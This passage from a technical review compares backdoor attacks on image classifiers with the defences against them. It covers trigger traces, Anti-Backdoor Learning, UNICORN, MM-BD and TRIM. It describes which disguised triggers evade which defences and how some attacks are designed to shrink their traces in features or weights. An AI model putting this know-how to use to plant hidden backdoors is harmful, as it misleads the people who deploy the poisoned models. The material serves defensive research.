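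Their results for spectral signatures look even worse, but probably more because of the high poisoning rates than the disguise. Averaged over attacks and networks on CIFAR-100, the ASR after the defence was 41% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, 64% at 1%, 80% at 5% and 95% at 20%. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so a dirty-label attack at a rate of 1% adds about as many poisoned images to the target class as there are clean ones, and at 5% it adds five times as many. The method looks for a minority of unusual images, but at rates of 5% and above most of the images in the target class are poisoned.

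Abad and colleagues also ran every defence with its default settings. They considered this the only fair approach but acknowledged that it probably made several defences look weaker than they are. One newer clustering defence left an ASR of 93.8% even against the BadNets patch, so that failure can't be due to a disguised trigger. When they repeated one BadNets experiment ten times, the ASR varied widely for more than half of the defences, so a single run is weak evidence of how well a defence works.

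On the full ImageNet collection, the type of trigger made little difference to how well defences worked. One newer defence kept the ASR at or below 0.7% for patches, blended patterns and warps, with clean accuracy of about 71%. Nearly all the other defences either left the backdoor working or ruined the network's accuracy, and some didn't finish within the time limit. Their failure against warps on ImageNet is therefore not evidence that the warps caused it.

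## What disguised triggers still leave behind, and the defences that use it

A defence can miss a backdoor because it examines the wrong trace. Tajalli and colleagues therefore measured the traces rather than counting how many defences each attack gets past. They ran ten attacks on four datasets, nine of the attacks at two poisoning rates, producing 76 backdoored ResNet-18 networks. For each network, they measured how much the trigger changes an image, how far apart clean and poisoned images are in the network's feature space, and how strongly individual parts of the network respond to the trigger.

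The researchers knew every trigger and which training images they had poisoned. A large value therefore means that there is a trace to find, but a defender without this knowledge might not find it.

### Features and channels

For the features, Tajalli and colleagues use the silhouette score from activation clustering, (*b* − *a*)/max(*a*, *b*), where *a* is an image's average distance to its own group and *b* is its distance to the other. Activation clustering has to guess the two groups, but here the true groups, clean and poisoned, are known. A score near 0 means that the groups mix. An image that is twice as far from the other group as from its own scores 0.5. Tajalli and colleagues measure the distances on a two-dimensional map of the features made with t-SNE, which keeps similar images close together but distorts longer distances.

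To find the parts of the network that carry the backdoor, they use the trigger-activated change (TAC). If *A*ₖ(*x*) is the map of responses, or channel, that filter *k* produces for image *x*, and *T*(*x*) is the same image with the trigger, then

$$\text{TAC}_k=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\big\|A_k(T(x))-A_k(x)\big\|_2 .$$

The study reports the largest value in the last convolutional layer. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training set poisoned. The PSNR is for the triggered images, which in Narcissus carry a stronger trigger than the poisoned images. "Style change" refers to the attack by Cheng, Liu and colleagues that uses an image generator.

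| Attack | PSNR | ASR | Silhouette score | Largest TAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 25.8 dB | 100% | 0.507 | 3.9 |
| Blended pattern | 21.0 dB | 99.8% | 0.473 | 3.1 |
| WaNet | 31.5 dB | 98.5% | 0.382 | 10.7 |
| BppAttack | 40.5 dB | 99.8% | 0.500 | 8.5 |
| Narcissus | 14.9 dB | 100% | 0.491 | 6.2 |
| Style change | 14.0 dB | 100% | 0.519 | 6.4 |

BppAttack, which only reduces the number of colour levels, changes an image less than the patch does, with a mean squared error about 29 times smaller. Yet the network separates clean from poisoned images almost as clearly as it does for the patch (silhouette scores of 0.500 and 0.507, respectively). On the other three datasets, BppAttack scored higher than the patch at this poisoning rate.

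The largest TAC was also about 1.5 to 4 times higher for WaNet and BppAttack than for the patch on all four datasets, possibly because a network must greatly amplify a faint change for that change to override the object in the picture. But the measure is unstable. It typically varied by about 17% when Tajalli and colleagues retrained the same attack, and the patch's value on CIFAR-10 doubled to 8.0 when they poisoned 150 images instead of 2,500.

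TAC has another weakness, which is that a strong trigger also changes the channels of a clean network. The study therefore adds a measure called TUP, which divides a channel's TAC in the backdoored network by its TAC in a clean one. It then multiplies the result by the channel's UCLC, an upper limit on how much the channel can amplify a change in its input:

$$\text{TUP}_k=\frac{\text{TAC}_k^{\text{backdoored}}}{\text{TAC}_k^{\text{clean}}}\cdot\text{UCLC}_k .$$

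On CIFAR-10, TUP averaged over the channels was 21.0 for BppAttack, 16.2 for the patch, 9.3 for WaNet and 3.7 for the blended pattern. The order was the same in five training runs with different random seeds and for three target labels. This is fairly solid evidence that BppAttack leaves a larger trace inside the network than the patch does, but whether WaNet also does depends on the measure.

### Warped images in separate groups

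WaNet has the lowest silhouette score in the table. In the feature map, its poisoned images form several groups, one for each original class. The silhouette score is calculated as if these were one widely scattered group, so the distance *a* is large and the score is low. The low score therefore may not mean that the poisoned images blend in with the clean ones.

Tajalli and colleagues therefore compare each group *p* separately with the clean images of the target class *t*. Their class-specific Davies–Bouldin index (CDBI) is

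$$\text{CDBI}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\frac{S_t+S_p}{M_{t,p}},$$

where *S* is the average distance of a group's images from its centre, *M* is the distance between the two centres, and *P* is the set of original classes. A high value means that the groups overlap. WaNet scored 0.641, almost the same as BppAttack's 0.640 and slightly more than the patch's 0.574. At this value, the centres are about one and a half times as far apart as the two spreads combined, so the warped images are scattered but not hidden.

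This conclusion depends partly on the two-dimensional map. When Tajalli and colleagues calculated CDBI from the original features, the ranking of attacks correlated only moderately with the ranking from the map (0.52 on CIFAR-10).

### Does visibility predict the other traces?

Tajalli and colleagues ranked the 76 networks by each measure and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means two measures put the networks in the same order, and −1 means the order is reversed. Pairs of image measures had an average correlation of 0.66, and pairs of feature measures averaged 0.57. The average was −0.11 between image and feature measures and −0.24 between image and weight measures.

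The data don't establish that fainter triggers leave larger traces in the network, although the negative values might suggest this and the study's title, *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, implies it. The 76 networks come from only ten attacks. When the researchers allowed for this, the 95% confidence interval for images and weights ran from −0.41 to 0.07, which includes zero. The data do show that a trigger's visibility predicts little about its traces in features or weights.

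### Why a failed attack looks well hidden

A network that hasn't learned the trigger processes a ship image containing the trigger like any other ship image. The trigger barely changes the image's features, and no channel responds strongly to it. In measurements of features and weights, a backdoor that the network has barely learned therefore looks well hidden.

When Tajalli and colleagues trained a small vision transformer on poisoned CIFAR-10 images, the patch still had an attack success rate of 100%, but WaNet's fell to 22.1% and BppAttack's to 3.5%. They also measured how far each trigger shifts the distribution of features, using the discriminant sliced-Wasserstein distance. Between ResNet-18 and the transformer, this distance fell from 1.91 to 0.02 for BppAttack and from 1.83 to 0.29 for WaNet. It rose from 2.01 to 2.72 for the patch, which both networks learned.

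The effect also appears within a single attack. In five ResNet-18 runs that differed only in the random seed, WaNet's ASR ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%. TUP was 5.5 and 6.6 in the two runs with a weaker backdoor and between 8.9 and 9.6 in the others. A paper that reports a small trace should therefore also report the same network's ASR.

However, failed attacks don't explain the main result. After Tajalli and colleagues removed the 15 networks with an ASR below 60%, the same attacks still left the smallest traces in images, features and weights, and no single attack left the smallest trace in all three.

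### Attacks aimed at features or weights

Some researchers design attacks to leave smaller traces in a network's features or weights (for example, Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025, in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*). Tajalli and colleagues trained 15 CIFAR-10 networks with an attack designed to reduce the traces in features and 15 with one designed to reduce those in weights. They compared these with 28 networks that had patch, blended, WaNet or BppAttack backdoors.

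The attack aimed at features had silhouette scores between 0.02 and 0.20, while the lowest score in the comparison group was 0.37. The attack aimed at weights had UCLC values between 3.4 and 4.6, while the attacks it was compared with had values of at least 6.0. These differences held in every run, so both designs reduce the traces they target.

These attacks don't remove every trace, even in the same part of the network. The attack aimed at features overlapped with the comparison group on the sliced-Wasserstein distance, and the attack aimed at weights overlapped with it on TAC. The feature attack's trigger was also easier to see than a patch, with a PSNR of 18.2 dB for triggered images on CIFAR-10. The feature attack often failed too, reaching an ASR of 60% in only two of the eight combinations of dataset and poisoning rate.

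### From a trace to a defence

A defender can't use most of these measures, because they require the trigger or a list of the poisoned images. Only UCLC can be computed from the weights alone. A clean CIFAR-10 network had a UCLC of 6.1, compared with 6.6 for the patch, 6.3 for WaNet and 9.4 for BppAttack. Retraining alone typically changes UCLC by about 17%, so a defender could use it to suspect the BppAttack network but not the other two.

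Tajalli and colleagues also ran ten existing defences on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette to test whether attacks that leave smaller traces get past them more easily. They controlled for the dataset and for the ASR before each defence was applied, since a weak backdoor is easy to remove. Visibility was most closely related to the results of methods that reconstruct the trigger, separation in the features to those of methods that look for poisoned images, and the weight measures to those of methods that repair the network. No measure predicted the results of all ten defences, so a defender who wants to use different traces needs more than one method.

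Some defences, such as frequency checks for faint noise or recolouring for a tint, suit a particular kind of disguise. Others rely on properties that many backdoors share.

### Poisoned images that a network learns too fast

A developer who trains the network can track how quickly it learns each image. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, tested nine attacks separately, each time poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10. In every case, the average loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones. For six of the attacks, the loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data.

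An attacker can't easily avoid this, because a trigger that the network learns slowly usually works less well or needs more poison.

The defender can't simply remove the images with the lowest loss, since some poisoned images still have a high loss early on and many clean ones have a low loss later. Anti-Backdoor Learning therefore holds back the clean images. For the first 20 of 100 passes, it minimises

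$$\sum_x \operatorname{sign}(L_x-\gamma)\,L_x ,$$

where *L*ₓ is the loss on image *x* and γ is 0.5. Training proceeds normally while an image's loss is above 0.5, which corresponds to a probability below 0.61 for its label. Once the loss drops below that, the sign changes and training pushes it back up. Clean images tend to stay near the threshold, but the loss on poisoned images falls so quickly that many end up well below it.

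The defender then sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss, or 500 in CIFAR-10. For the remaining passes, training lowers the average loss on the other images and raises it on these:

$$\min_\theta\;\; \text{average}_{\text{rest}}(L_x)\;-\;\text{average}_{\text{set aside}}(L_x).$$

The remaining data may still contain thousands of poisoned images. But they all rely on the same link between the trigger and the target label, so the 500 images can be enough to break that link.

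| Attack, CIFAR-10 | ASR, no defence | ASR, with the defence | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 100% | 3.0% | 85.4% | 86.1% |
| Blended pattern | 100% | 16.2% | 84.5% | 84.1% |
| Input-aware | 100% | 18.5% | 83.9% | 85.3% |
| SIG | 99.5% | 0.1% | 84.2% | 88.3% |
| Turner and colleagues | 99.8% | 0% | 83.4% | 89.0% |
| Style change | 99.8% | 5.3% | 82.5% | 79.8% |

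The defence almost completely removes both SIG and the attack of Turner and colleagues, even though these attacks keep the correct labels. When the data contained no poison, the defence lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points.

Random flips and crops may explain part of the drop in ASR. Li and colleagues left them out when training the undefended networks, because they weaken some backdoors, but used them with every defence. The comparison is still informative, because three other defences with the same flips and crops left Turner and colleagues' attack with an ASR of 16% to 55%.

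The defence did worst against an attack that uses a mixture of ordinary objects as its trigger, which kept an ASR of 29.8%. The blended pattern also kept an ASR of more than 20% on traffic signs and on an ImageNet subset. Li and colleagues suspect that blended patterns and SIG's stripes are harder to isolate because they resemble things that occur in clean photographs. This may be true of the blended pattern, but the defence worked well against SIG.

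The main tests also used many poisoned images. If an attacker poisons only 150 CIFAR-10 images, at least 350 of the 500 images set aside would be clean, and training would then, by design, make the network worse at classifying them. The tests didn't include WaNet, BppAttack or a uniform tint.

Above all, the method requires control of training. Of the 183 papers Abad and colleagues reviewed, about a third describe defences that work during training, and nearly 60% describe defences for a finished network. Someone who buys a trained classifier can use only the second kind.

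### Searching for a trigger beyond the pixels

Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern to paste onto an image, but a warp or a photo filter isn't such a pattern. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, generalise the search by converting the image into another form first. The pasting formula becomes

$$\tilde x=\phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\phi(x)+m\odot t\big),$$

where φ converts the image and φ⁻¹ converts it back. If φ leaves the image alone, this is the old formula. If φ is a frequency transform, a small mask *m* can select a few frequencies, although the resulting change covers the whole picture.

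The defender doesn't know which conversion suits the trigger, so UNICORN learns one. It uses two small networks to represent φ and φ⁻¹, and adjusts them together with the mask and the pattern *t* until the classifier gives the altered images the label being tested. It repeats this for every label and needs only a few clean images, ten per class in the main experiments.

Such a flexible search could cheat by painting a plane into every picture, which would make even a clean network answer "plane". UNICORN therefore restricts it in several ways:

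- Converting an image and converting it back, without a trigger, must return nearly the same image.
- The mask may cover at most 10% of the converted image.
- The altered image must have an SSIM above 0.85 with the original.
- A small part of the network's inner response must be enough to produce the target label.

To test the last condition, UNICORN takes the output *h* of the last convolutional layer for an altered image *x̃*. It keeps about a tenth of these values, selected by a mask *m*′, and replaces the others with those of an unrelated image *x*′:

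$$m'\odot h(\tilde x)+(1-m')\odot h(x').$$

If the network still gives the target label, those few values override everything else in the picture, as expected of a backdoor. On one type of network, the reconstructed triggers had an average ASR of 94% with this condition and about 65% without it.

The table shows how often the reconstructed trigger produced the target label on new images, for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10.

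| Real trigger | Neural Cleanse | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92.4% | 99.6% |
| Blended pattern | 90.8% | 99.7% |
| SIG | 89.7% | 99.2% |
| Three photo filters | 63.6–73.9% | 94.6–97.5% |
| WaNet | 61.9% | 99.95% |
| BppAttack | 55.8% | 99.3% |

The gain is small for patterns added to the pixels and large for filters, warps and reduced colour depth. UNICORN averaged 95.6% over all eight triggers and eleven combinations of network and dataset, and its lowest result was 82.3%, for BppAttack on MobileNetV2. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) repeats the average, but it describes the US research programme that funded UNICORN, so it isn't independent confirmation.

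The same report suggests that such searches succeed because a backdoored network's output often changes little when a triggered input changes slightly. The search therefore doesn't have to find the exact trigger. Wang and colleagues likewise found that their reconstructed triggers could differ from the real ones and still work.

These percentages show that the search finds a working trigger in a backdoored network, but they are not detection rates. A detector must also find no trigger in a clean network, which is difficult because small universal perturbations can mislead clean networks too. The tests also left out triggers that a generator designs for each image, which one mask and one pattern might not reproduce in any converted form.

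### An abnormal margin for one class

*MM-BD* (2022) describes a test that doesn't reconstruct the trigger. It uses the margin of a class, which is the amount by which the class's score exceeds the highest score of any other class. For each class *y*, the defender searches for the input that makes this margin as large as possible:

$$r_y=\max_x\Big(s_y(x)-\max_{k\ne y}s_k(x)\Big).$$

Here *s*ₖ is the network's score for class *k*. The input *x* does not have to resemble a photograph, so the defender needs no clean images. If one class has a far larger maximum than the others, it is probably the target of a backdoor.

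Poisoned training can produce such a margin because the network learns to give the target label whatever else the image shows. This strengthens the target's score and weakens the scores that compete with it. It happens whether the trigger is a patch, a warp or a tint, and *MM-BD* makes no assumption about the type of trigger. *MM-BD* also reports accurate detection whether the trigger works on images from many classes or from only one, and STRIP and Neural Cleanse can fail in the one-class case. A separate repair step, which does need a few clean images, removed most of the backdoors.

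The test compares classes, so it should have difficulty when many of them are targets. In *IU*, for example, each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes has its own trigger, so there may be no single class that stands out. A clean network could also have an unusually large margin for a class that is very easy to recognise.

### Removing suspicious regions from an image

A customer who can only submit images and read the predicted labels can't inspect features, weights or scores. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, propose a defence for this situation called TRIM. It uses a general segmentation program to divide the incoming image into regions. It then removes one region at a time, fills the gap to match the surroundings, and asks the classifier again. A region *i* is suspicious if

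$$f(\tilde x_i)\ne f(x),$$

where *f* gives the predicted label and *x̃*ᵢ is the image without that region. Finally, TRIM fills in all suspicious regions of the original image together and uses the new prediction.

Removing a dog's head could also change the label, so TRIM skips regions larger than a quarter of the image. It also stores the features of regions it has already tested and reuses the result when a similar region appears. After 1,000 images, it needed to test only 10% of regions on CIFAR-10 and 28% on a ten-class ImageNet dataset.

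On CIFAR-10, TRIM cut the average ASR across five kinds of trigger from 97.9% to 3.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 85.8%. On the ImageNet collection, the average ASR fell from 78.5% to 5.1%. However, one of the five attacks had an ASR of only 10.5% before the defence, so its low ASR afterwards is weak evidence that TRIM works.

*Beyond Small Patches* claims to cover triggers of any type, shape or location, but its tests support a narrower claim. Every trigger in the main comparison, including the blended one, measured 3×3 pixels. In further tests, TRIM reduced the ASR of VSSC, which adds an ordinary object, from 91.6% to 5.1%. It did worst against input-aware triggers, leaving an ASR of 16.3%. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy explain that triggers specific to one image are harder to isolate and less likely to match stored regions.

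None of their attacks used a warp, fewer colour levels or a uniform tint. Such a trigger covers the whole image, so it remains after any one region is removed, and the label may never change. In Poison Ink's own tests, the attack still worked after the most important region was replaced with clean content, which suggests that TRIM would have the same problem.

TRIM is also slow with its better filling method, taking about seven seconds per ImageNet picture. It is more sensitive to its settings than the paper's conclusion of robustness suggests. In a test with a larger patch, clean accuracy was 79.1% without TRIM. With TRIM, it was 73.1% when two regions had to be at least 0.95 similar to share a verdict, 62.0% at the default threshold of 0.90, and 24.9% at 0.80.
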